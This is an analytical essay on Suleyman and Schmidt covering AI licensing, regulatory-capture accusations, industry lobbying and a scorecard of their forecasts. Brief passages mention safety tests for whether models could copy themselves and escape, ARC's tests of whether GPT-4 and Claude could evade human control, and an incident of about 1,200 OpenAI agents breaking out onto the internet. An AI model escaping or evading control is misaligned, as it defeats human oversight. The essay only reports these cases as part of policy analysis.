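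His own products are harder to explain. Pi was a friendly companion, and he wants Copilot to be one too. According to TelecomTalk, Suleyman introduced a new version of Copilot in April 2025 by saying that "it's yours" and that it remembers "who you are". One important difference is that Microsoft doesn't tell Copilot that it may deserve rights. But people become attached to a machine because of how it talks to them, and few will have read its training documents. A less impressed reader, replying on LessWrong to *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, had worried that Suleyman would end up denying any ethical concern about digital minds, and in September he came very close to doing so.

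### The staff protest

Suleyman gave that Copilot presentation on April 4, 2025, at Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary celebration. Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer at the company, interrupted him, called him a war profiteer and accused Microsoft of selling AI weapons to the Israeli military. Suleyman thanked her for the protest and said he heard her. The Associated Press had reported in February that Israel's military was using models from Microsoft and OpenAI to help choose targets. Another engineer, Vaniya Agrawal, interrupted a later session with Satya Nadella and his predecessors, Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer.

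Microsoft dismissed Aboussad, saying she could have raised her concerns privately instead of disrupting the event. Agrawal had already given notice, and the company made her leave at once. In May, Microsoft said that reviews by its own staff and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

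That August, *The Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened another review and found evidence that supported parts of the report. In September it cut the unit off from some of its storage and AI services but kept its other business with the Israeli military.

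Suleyman ran consumer AI, not cloud sales, and nothing suggests that he approved these contracts. Aboussad confronted him largely because he was the executive on stage and had said so much about using AI for good. The episode is therefore weak evidence about his sincerity, but stronger evidence about the company he relies on to carry out his ideas.

The episode shows that a cloud company is a choke point. Once Microsoft decided to act, it could take a powerful tool away from a government unit within weeks, which is the kind of control that *The Coming Wave* calls for. But its first review missed what journalists then found, and the two employees who had raised the alarm in public no longer worked there by the time it acted. Microsoft may have been entitled to dismiss someone for stopping a speech, but other employees will still have drawn conclusions about what happens to people who object.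 Suleyman wants a safety culture in which employees speak up.

### Whether he has to build it himself

Suleyman defends his work at Microsoft by arguing that safe systems won't exist unless somebody who cares about safety builds them. This argument follows from his advice that critics should become practitioners. He adds that unsafe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster because they have fewer restrictions, and that companies and governments can solve this problem only by working together. If Microsoft was going to build very powerful AI anyway, it is probably better to have someone in charge who says publicly that nobody knows how to contain it.

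But almost every leading AI company was founded or is run by someone who says the same. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and now have a model that Suleyman considers dangerous. Each new laboratory that enters the field to be the careful one also gives the others another competitor to stay ahead of.

The defense is therefore convincing only to the extent that Suleyman does things another executive in his job wouldn't. His preference for narrow systems and his refusal to design AI that claims to be conscious may qualify, since both could cost Microsoft some sales. Most of his other measures have cost the company little so far. Giving outside evaluators the right to publish their findings would be a better sign, as would letting someone outside Microsoft order a halt. Suleyman can't commit Microsoft to either on his own, but he could ask its board for both and make its answer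 public.

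## Licences for AI developers and the regulatory-capture accusation

Suleyman's call for government licences could protect established AI companies from new competitors more directly than any other proposal in these books. How much it would protect them depends on who would need a licence and what it would cost to get one.

### What Suleyman asked for

Suleyman and Bhaskar propose licences with stricter conditions for more capable systems. The same step of their plan includes a tax on automation. That is an odd request from someone trying to enrich an AI company, because the tax would make AI less attractive to employers who want to replace staff.

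When the book came out, Suleyman gave aviation as his model for licensing, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). He said very strict licensing had made aviation "unbelievably safe". He also thought the reasoning behind export controls on China could apply at home, to limit who develops the most powerful AI, which is close to what his critics fear.

But Suleyman did not treat licensing as urgent. He told Axios that AI was doing no real harm at that stage, and that companies would welcome government involvement when their models were "100x larger" than the best of the day. Inflection was then planning to use about three times the computing power that had gone into GPT-4. A licence required only at the size Suleyman described would have neither burdened Inflection nor protected it from competitors for years. Suleyman also said he would rather act too early than too late,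 which is hard to reconcile with waiting that long.

Mustafa Suleyman wanted a quicker rule for chips. TechCentral quotes him as saying that the United States should make every buyer of Nvidia's chips accept "at least the voluntary commitments" on safety that leading AI companies had given the White House. Inflection had already made those commitments, so the rule would have added little to its obligations while making its rivals accept the same ones. But the rule might also have lost Nvidia, an Inflection investor, some customers.

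### The same idea from OpenAI and Microsoft

Sam Altman had proposed licences four months before the book appeared. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he asked for an agency that would license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed that models pass safety tests before release, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape, and that independent experts check the results.

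Altman offered senators two ways to decide which models needed a licence. The easier was to measure the computing power used in training, though the limit would have to change as methods improved. He preferred to judge models by what they could do, such as help someone create a new biological agent or manipulate people's beliefs. Either way, he wanted to spare start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and modify. He said the pressure "should be on us", and on Google and the few other leaders.

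Altman also told the senators that he owned no equity in OpenAI, which weakens the simplest version of the self-interest charge against him. But when Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to lead the field, Altman said there were benefits as well as dangers, because a small number of companies would be easier to watch. Both a regulator and a company that expected to be one of the few might well hold that view.

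Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published the following week, endorsed Altman's call and extended it to data centers. Developers of highly capable models would have to notify a regulator before large training runs, assess the risks and let outside experts test the results. Data-center operators would need their own licences, which would require them to meet security standards. They would also have to know who their customers were, as banks do. Like Altman, Microsoft thought computing power was a workable initial threshold but capabilities would be a better one in the long run.

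Microsoft rents out data centers, so this second licence could have protected its position in a market that it and a few other companies already dominated. Microsoft anticipated this objection and wrote that developers should have several licensed suppliers to choose from and could get licences for their own data centers. It also offered to help governments decide which models should need a licence and what developers should have to do to get one. Governments could probably have used the help, but accepting it would have let Microsoft influence the rules for its competitors.

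In September 2023, the month Suleyman's book came out, Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* supported a plan from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for licensing under an independent oversight body. So Suleyman's proposal was fairly conventional among AI executives at the time. He may have reached it independently, but agreement among three executives with similar interests doesn't amount to three separate pieces of evidence that licences are a good idea.

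### How a licence can become a moat

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation because governments can do things for them that they can't do for themselves, such as keep out new competitors. Such a rule may be worth millions to each established company while costing each customer very little, so the companies lobby hard for it and the customers hardly notice.

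One of Stigler's examples came from aviation, Suleyman's favorite industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly on American routes, had not let a single new major airline start since its creation in 1938. A different agency certified planes as safe. Congress later abolished the board but kept the safety rules, and flying kept getting safer. So a government can license a technology for safety without limiting the number of competitors, provided it keeps safety licensing separate from decisions about who may compete.

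Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in 1983 why well-meaning people can support bad rules of this sort. In his example, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied a respectable public argument for the laws, and the bootleggers could quietly support the same politicians.

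Yandle's story is useful here because nobody in it has to lie. The Baptists can be sincere, and even right about alcohol, while the bootleggers profit from the law. An executive who warns about AI and owns an AI company could be both Baptist and bootlegger, so proof that he is sincere wouldn't show that his proposal was harmless.

A licence can keep out competitors most simply by imposing a fixed cost. Suppose that tests, lawyers and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year. A company with a budget of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. Before the licence, the large company could outspend the start-up by 500 to 1. Afterwards, the large company would have $9.99 billion left and the start-up $10 million, so the ratio would be 999 to 1.

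A size threshold changes this result. The table uses illustrative figures to compare a licence that every developer needs with one that only developers with budgets above $100 million need.

| Developer's yearly budget | Share spent if everyone needs a licence | Share spent if only developers above $100 million need one |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $200 million | 5% | 5% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

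The threshold exempts the start-up until it grows. The company with $200 million is now the worst off, because it needs the licence and is still small enough for the cost to matter. A company whose budget grew from $99 million to $101 million would owe about a tenth of its budget. Inflection was well above the threshold, and the licence would have cost it less than 1% of the $1.3 billion it raised in 2023, so Suleyman had little reason to fear the expense. The licence would also have given him little advantage, since his main competitors, Google and OpenAI, could afford it more easily than he could.

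A threshold defined by computing power may also apply to smaller companies over time if lawmakers don't update it. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in six years. Altman and Microsoft recognized that such a threshold would need to change.

Not every safety rule favors large companies. Suleyman's suggestion that frontier developers spend a fifth of their research budgets on safety would take the same share from each of them. A fixed fee does more to protect large companies from smaller competitors. So does a licence that takes a year to get, because a large company can keep selling its existing products while it waits.

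Capture can also happen in subtler ways. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who don't understand a new technology turn for advice to the companies that do, and those companies have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption, and that lawyers, teachers and doctors might also attempt it by pressing an AI regulator to protect their jobs from the technology. A central licensing agency could therefore end up either too strict or too lenient with AI companies.

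### Who made the accusation, and what they had at stake

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied Yandle's terms to AI in June 2023. He wrote that the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in many AI start-ups that such a cartel could shut out, though it had also bought shares in OpenAI.

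Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, Google's AI research team, made a similar charge that October. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies didn't want to compete with open source, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, which benefit from free models.

Yann LeCun was more personal, and in the same month accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which let outside developers download its Llama models. A licence that made developers responsible for every copy of a model would have hurt Meta much more than OpenAI, which kept control of its best models.

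In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups, which his own venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, invests in.

All four accusers had something to gain from lighter rules. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of such accusations when companies make them, and cites Andreessen and LeCun among its examples. But it would be inconsistent to dismiss the critics because of their interests while insisting that readers judge Suleyman's arguments on their merits.

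Their argument that licensing could hurt start-ups that don't need a licence is quite strong. A size threshold spares a start-up that trains a small model, but many start-ups build on large models that others have published, and they would suffer if the licence made publishing those models too risky. Altman's promise to protect open source doesn't fully answer this, because it covers only models below the threshold.

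*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to be catastrophic, restricting who may develop it would give the few permitted developers enormous power over everyone else. This objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and Suleyman ought to take it seriously, since concentrated power is one of the dangers in his own book. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) also opposes licences, calling them impractical and bad for competition, but recommends keeping two parts of the idea, enforceable standards and a dedicated regulator.

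The main reply to the regulatory-capture accusation is that the cost of training is already a barrier to entry. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that worries about regulatory barriers to entry "just simply" don't apply when a training run costs a billion dollars. A $10 million licence would add 1% to that. Hassabis rejected the accusation when LeCun made it. The best test of the accusation is how the companies responded when legislators proposed rules.

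### What the companies lobbied for

A company that wanted licences to keep out competitors should have kept asking for them, but Altman had stopped by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, appeared beside him and also urged light regulation. Political control of Washington had changed since 2023, and Republican leaders wanted fewer rules, so both companies may have been saying what lawmakers wanted to hear. If so, that is also a reason to question their enthusiasm for licences in 2023.

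Their private lobbying had been less supportive of regulation from the start. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials the previous year that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and so shouldn't face the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act. Google and Microsoft had also argued that those duties should fall on companies that use AI in risky ways, not on the makers of general-purpose models. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues about attempts to raise the computing threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced, and to widen the exemption for open source. These changes would have weakened any protection the rules gave large developers from competitors. In 2025, after the act became law, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code on how to comply with it, but Meta refused.

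A California bill, SB 1047, offered a clearer test in 2024. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down, but at first only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Like Altman's proposal, it spared small developers and called for tests and audits, but it didn't require a licence. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI said the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Microsoft doesn't appear to have taken a public position of its own. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

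The opposition wouldn't have surprised Stigler, because a law that burdens only large companies doesn't protect them from competition. But it is awkward for Altman, who had told senators that large companies should bear the burden.

SB 53, California's 2025 safety-framework law, is milder. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they followed federal or European arrangements. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps fund, opposed the bill. Meta called it a step in the right direction after Newsom signed it.

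New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that an early version might expose smaller companies to multimillion-dollar fines. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, denied this. The AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta and IBM founded, campaigned against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version. Google and Microsoft seem to have said little about it under their own names.

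The largest companies lobbied hardest against state AI laws in general. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for the ban. OpenAI had already asked the White House for relief from state laws. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in 2026 the White House again asked Congress to override many of them.

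Federal disclosures show that lobbying budgets differ widely, although the figures cover every subject a company lobbies on, not only AI. In 2024 Meta spent about $24 million, Google's parent Alphabet about $15 million and Microsoft about $10 million. OpenAI spent $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, and Meta about $26 million.

Election spending has since been far larger than these sums. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules and has campaigned against Bores, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta set aside $65 million for state elections in 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules.

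Anthropic is therefore the only one of the five that has put much money behind new rules, which makes Sacks's accusation more plausible against it than against the others. The laws it backed exempt the start-ups that Sacks says they damage, but they could still help Anthropic against larger rivals. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so a law that requires developers to publish one costs it little and may cost a less careful rival of the same size more. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. The public also benefits from such a law if the practices are good.

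### Experts' greater fear was weak rules

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024 to find out what regulatory capture would look like in AI and how companies were trying to bring it about. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

Most of the experts interviewed feared industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Companies using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews, and two of those three experts doubted it was happening. Most also thought companies had not yet captured American policy, though many worried about how much influence they had.

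In 15 interviews, experts said that companies steer the policy debate, for instance by promoting arguments against regulation or drawing attention to one problem and away from another. Experts raised lobbying in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10. A European expert pointed out that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry.

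The sample is small, and the researchers chose interviewees partly because they could reach them. But most of the lobbying fights came after the interviews, and the largest companies generally behaved as the majority had feared. One of the two doubters had reasoned that AI companies weren't seeking barriers to competition because they had yet to succeed commercially, and they now have.

The finding about the policy debate also applies to the books, which reviewers criticized for neglecting the harms of products already on sale. A book can have this kind of influence even if its author neither wants nor mentions a licence.

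Wei and colleagues propose reducing the risk of capture by giving governments more technical staff and funding research independently of the industry. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on the campaigns against tobacco and oil companies, and recommends binding rules on how officials and companies deal with each other. Either measure would make a licence less vulnerable to capture, since an agency that could set its own threshold wouldn't need Microsoft's help to do it.

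### A regulator that AI companies would pay for

In July 2026, Hassabis revived the licensing idea in a form that suits the industry better. He proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Suleyman and his boss, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Sacks more or less endorsed it too, and thought it better than direct government regulation.

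The leading AI companies would fund the body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Developers would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the body could make them compulsory for any such model sold in the United States, a requirement very like licensing.

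FINRA's history is discouraging. Kahn cites a consulting firm that thought at least 13 risky brokerages deserved to be publicly labelled as restricted in the first year FINRA had that power, but FINRA labelled none. A former head of enforcement said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay the occasional fine than to obey the rules. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety nonprofit, accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted a clear timetable for compulsory rules and independent audits.

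Suleyman's support for this plan is easier to criticize than his original proposal. In 2023 he ran a start-up and wanted the government to issue licences. By 2026 he was an executive at Microsoft, one of the companies that would presumably fund the regulator. He may have concluded that the Trump administration would accept nothing stronger, and an imperfect body could still be better than none. But the main danger now is that the regulator will be too lenient with Microsoft. The danger that it will keep out Microsoft's competitors is much smaller.

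### Why the moat accusation fits Schmidt badly

Schmidt argued for years against government rules of almost any kind, although he had more reason than Suleyman to want barriers to competition. When *The Age of AI* came out, he owned billions of dollars of Alphabet stock and part of Anthropic, and a costly licence might have protected both investments.

In December 2021, a month after the book appeared, Schmidt asked an interviewer, "Why don't we wait until something bad happens", and then work out how to regulate AI. The Tech Transparency Project, which quotes the remark, says he thought regulation would make American companies lose their advantage over China. The remark fits poorly with the book's proposals for guidelines and licensing. Schmidt may have meant voluntary guidelines, or the licensing idea may have come more from his co-authors. Either way, he wasn't using the book to campaign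 for licences.

In 2023, more than a thousand technologists and researchers signed a letter asking for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. He opposed the pause, saying it would "simply benefit China". A pause might have helped Google, which was then trying to catch up with OpenAI, so his Alphabet shares don't easily explain his opposition.

Schmidt proposed his alternative on NBC that May, two days before Altman asked the Senate for licences. Fortune reports that he wanted "an agreement among the key players" to avoid a race to the bottom, because he thought early government rules were always too restrictive. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible," he said. But outsiders were already testing the best models. Microsoft noted the same month that experts from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center had checked whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's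 Claude could evade human control. Schmidt had also willingly drafted laws for Congress as chair of the NSCAI, so he evidently thought that government understood AI well enough to fund it.

An agreement among the leading companies wouldn't bind a newcomer that hadn't signed it, so it would give them little protection from new competitors. It would let the companies set their own limits without outside enforcement. Schmidt's record before *Genesis* therefore supports Whittaker and Suchman's 2021 complaint that he wanted to keep regulators away from Big Tech much better than it supports the charge that he wanted rules to keep out competitors.

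## The hype accusation tested against the books' forecasts

The hype charge depends on what AI can do, and several of Suleyman's and Schmidt's forecasts have now come due.

### Selling by warning

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg sells to investors. Someone who warns that Facebook can make people buy anything is repeating what Facebook tells advertisers. A Vice podcast later applied Vinsel's term to claims that AI will kill everyone.

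Vinsel was mostly criticizing academics and journalists, who have no product to sell. An executive who writes this way has more to gain, but he is also in a better position to know whether the claims are true.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to destroy the world both overestimate its power. They think both groups distract from the harm AI already does to workers, artists and people whom automated systems judge unfairly.

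Some reviewers found *The Coming Wave* alarmist without calling it a sales pitch. A reviewer for a US Air Force journal, published by Air University, praised some of the book's insights but concluded that it "overstates the threat of AI and synthetic biology". Another military reviewer, for NDU Press (2025), took the threat more seriously and suspected that the term "near-peer", which planners use for a rival of almost equal strength, was becoming obsolete because almost anyone could eventually use such technology. In *Book review*, a LessWrong reviewer agreed with Suleyman that huge changes were coming but thought an average reader would struggle to tell his warnings from ordinary hype.

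In the first chapter, Suleyman and Bhaskar predict that some people will call the book "overblown" and "another turn of the hype cycle". They attribute such reactions to "pessimism aversion", an emotional refusal to consider bad outcomes that they say is common among people in secure and powerful positions. That may describe some people, but like the self-interest charge against Suleyman, it doesn't show that its targets are wrong.

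The critics claim that the warnings exaggerate what AI can do and that they distract people from present harms. Either claim could be true without the other.

### How the forecasts turned out

*Book review* sensibly advises readers to take dated forecasts more seriously than undated ones. The table scores the authors' main forecasts as of early December 2026. "Early" means the deadline passed with the forecast only partly fulfilled, but events were moving in that direction. "Open" means the deadline has not yet passed.

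| Forecast | Due | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, 2023: AI turns $100,000 into $1 million with a little human help | 2024 | Missed |
| Suleyman, 2023: AI does the same with no help | 2026–2028 | Open |
| Suleyman, 2023: Inflection trains models 100 times larger than the best of the day | Early 2025 | Missed |
| Suleyman, 2023: AI matches people at a very wide range of tasks | 2026 | Met, on a loose reading |
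| Suleyman, 2023: AI gives criminals and other attackers more power | "The next few years" | Met |
| Suleyman, 2023: AI cyberattacks on an immense scale might threaten nation-states | None | Too vague |
| Suleyman, 2023: about 200 million people can train powerful models | 2033 | Open |
| Suleyman, 2026: AI can do most or all professional tasks | 2027 | Open |
| Schmidt, 2025: AI replaces most programmers | April 2026 | Early |
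| Schmidt, 2025: AI reaches general intelligence | 2028–2030 | Open |

#### The million-dollar test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine could count as intelligent if people couldn't tell its conversation from a person's. Because chatbots had almost passed this test, Suleyman (2023) proposed a replacement in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. Someone would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI would have to design a product, negotiate with manufacturers and run the marketing, though a person could open the bank account and approve some steps.

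In that essay he thought this "could be as little as two years away", a claim that is hard to prove wrong. He was bolder in the book, where, according to *Book review*, he expected an AI to pass within a year with a few minor human interventions, and probably within three to five years with none.

Nobody appears to have passed the test by the autumn of 2024, and very probably nobody could have. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced a year after that deadline, in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which is too low a rate for an AI to run a business.

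Progress since then has been very fast. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the same index. That may still be too low for a business that depends on many tasks going right. An AI with a 41.3% chance of success at each of five independent tasks would complete all five only about 1.2% of the time (0.413⁵). This calculation is too pessimistic, since an AI running a shop could notice its mistakes and try again, but it shows why Suleyman's test is harder than the index.

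The test also has flaws. Suleyman doesn't say whether the $1 million is revenue or profit. Few human shopkeepers could multiply their money by ten in a few months, and if thousands of people set the same AI to work, they would compete away each other's profits. A very capable AI might therefore fail the test, and a mediocre one might pass by luck.

Suleyman thought there should probably be a pause before anybody released such a system. A salesman wouldn't normally ask for that, but the pause would have had little effect on Suleyman's company, Inflection. In September 2023 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that Inflection wasn't building AI that could act autonomously.

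#### Models a hundred times larger

In the same interview, Suleyman said Inflection would within 18 months be training models 100 times larger than the best of the day. Press reports had described a plan to use about three times the computing power behind GPT-4, so the claim was startling even then. He left for Microsoft six months later, and Inflection turned to business software.

This is the closest thing to plain hype in his record, and it was about his own company's product, not a danger. Inflection would also soon need more money from investors.

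The book's forecast about AI in general was more accurate. Suleyman and Bhaskar wrote in 2023 that AI would probably need no more than three years to match people at "a very wide range of tasks". By late 2026 AI was better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, and matched professionals on about two in five freelance projects. Readers may disagree about whether that is "a very wide range", but believing the forecast in 2023 would have prepared them better than dismissing it. Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023) gave listeners a stronger version, that a machine might replicate human intelligence within three years, which has not clearly happened.

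#### Cyberattacks and cheap tools

Suleyman told VentureBeat in 2023 that everyone had missed "a whole middle layer of risk coming over the next few years" (*DeepMind cofounder is tired of knee-jerk bad takes about AI*). He said AI would help people achieve whatever goals they had, so it would also help bad actors.

For more than two years this looked premature. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants at a January 2026 discussion broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals still relied on fake emails, stolen passwords and known software flaws because these methods worked.

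On November 3, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that AI was finding old flaws at a new scale, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. But three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked" increase since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

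The NCSC's explanation is close to Suleyman's. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to better ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. In December it went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

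Suleyman was right that AI would strengthen attackers within a few years. The larger attacks he and Bhaskar feared, big enough to threaten nation-states, have not happened. That warning is almost impossible to score because they gave no date and said the likelihood might be small.

His forecasts about access also require a distinction between using a powerful model and training one. Marketplace reported his estimate that about 20 organizations could train powerful models in 2023 and that perhaps 200 million people would be able to within a decade. Many people can now use a powerful model cheaply, as the NCSC's warning shows, but his forecast was about training, and it has seven years left.

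Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Meta's release of Llama 2, a free model, had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe and was "actually good". He was worried about much larger models in the future. He admitted that having raised so much money gave him "a bit of a total conflict of interest" in saying so, and hoped that other people would make the argument too. His praise for Llama 2 makes it unlikely that he was trying to frighten the public away from a competitor's free product.

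#### AI out of control

He may have understated the danger in one respect. He told 80,000 Hours that people misusing AI was the near-term problem, and that models escaping human control were something to think about in roughly ten years. Three years later he cited an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents broke out onto the internet. The forecast could still turn out right, because he had meant a threat of mass harm and that incident was not one. But an executive trying to make AI sound as frightening as possible would not have put the most frightening scenario a decade away.

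He also gave only a "nontrivial" chance of some existential threat within those ten years. This matters when critics treat all warnings alike. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes two works that predict superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Completely refuting those works would leave most of *The Coming Wave* unaffected.

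#### Office work

In DeepMind's early years, when Suleyman warned technology executives about pitchforks, he thought AI would replace "intellectual manual labor" over the next few decades. By February 2026, according to CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*, he had told the *Financial Times* that AI would perform as well as people on "most, if not all, professional tasks" in 12 to 18 months. He gave lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers as examples.

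According to the headline of *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026), Microsoft's AI chief predicted that all white-collar work would be automated within 18 months. A commentary from UTS (2026), an Australian university, called the forecast part of "the AI hype train". CXM's *Microsoft's AI Chief Says AI Will Replace White-Collar Workers in 18 Months* pointed out that Microsoft was building the products he described, and said his framing reflected the company's commercial ambitions as much as independent analysis.

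In June he corrected the impression on *The Verge*'s podcast, saying he had been talking about "tasks" and not "jobs". Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* treated this as a retraction. He did say "tasks" in February, but he also said they would be "fully automated", as quoted in Tech.co's *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A 'Jobs Apocalypse'*. If a machine can do all or nearly all of an accountant's tasks, it is hard to see why the accountant's job would be safe. In June he described a helper, which is a much milder forecast.

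Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had softened their own warnings about jobs the month before. Perhaps they and Suleyman had learned how slowly offices change. They may also have noticed that the public disliked the warnings. *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that Suleyman's boss was meanwhile promoting AI agents that companies should treat like employees.

The deadline for the February forecast is not until 2027. Nine months after he made it, the best reported score on the Remote Labor Index was 41.3%, short of "most, if not all" but rising quickly enough that it is too early to call the forecast wrong. The effect on workplaces is much smaller. CXM cites a 2026 Gallup report in which only 12% of employees at organizations using AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. This result reflects how companies use AI and is weak evidence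 of what AI can do, but it is more relevant to accountants considering whether to leave the profession.

#### Schmidt on programmers and general intelligence

Schmidt's books have few dated forecasts, but he gave some in his April 2025 talk at the SCSP. He said the industry believed that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. He also said general intelligence, by which he meant AI as capable as the best people in every field, would arrive in three to five years. He called this set of beliefs the San Francisco consensus.

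AI now writes much of the code that people used to write. In October 2026, Infobae's article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reported figures from an Anthropic securities filing, including that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic wants to impress investors, but it could face legal trouble for misleading them. The company still had engineers, who directed and reviewed Claude's work.

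Anthropic is also an extreme case. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, published by MIT Sloan in September 2026, reported that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it.

Schmidt was therefore roughly right that AI would write most code, but wrong that it would replace programmers. His forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't be judged yet, and he weakened it four months later by writing that nobody knew how soon AGI would come.

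#### Where the exaggeration was

The three forecasts that missed were all too optimistic about abilities that customers or investors would pay for. Suleyman was wrong about how soon AI could run a business and how large Inflection's models would be, and Schmidt was wrong about how soon AI could replace programmers. The warning about attackers came true, and the one about AI escaping control may have been too relaxed.

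Ten forecasts are too few to prove much, and half of the dangers in these books have no date. Still, the record doesn't fit the idea that the authors invented dangers to make weak products look strong. If they exaggerated, it was more often by promising the product too soon, as technology executives usually do.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people from present harms?

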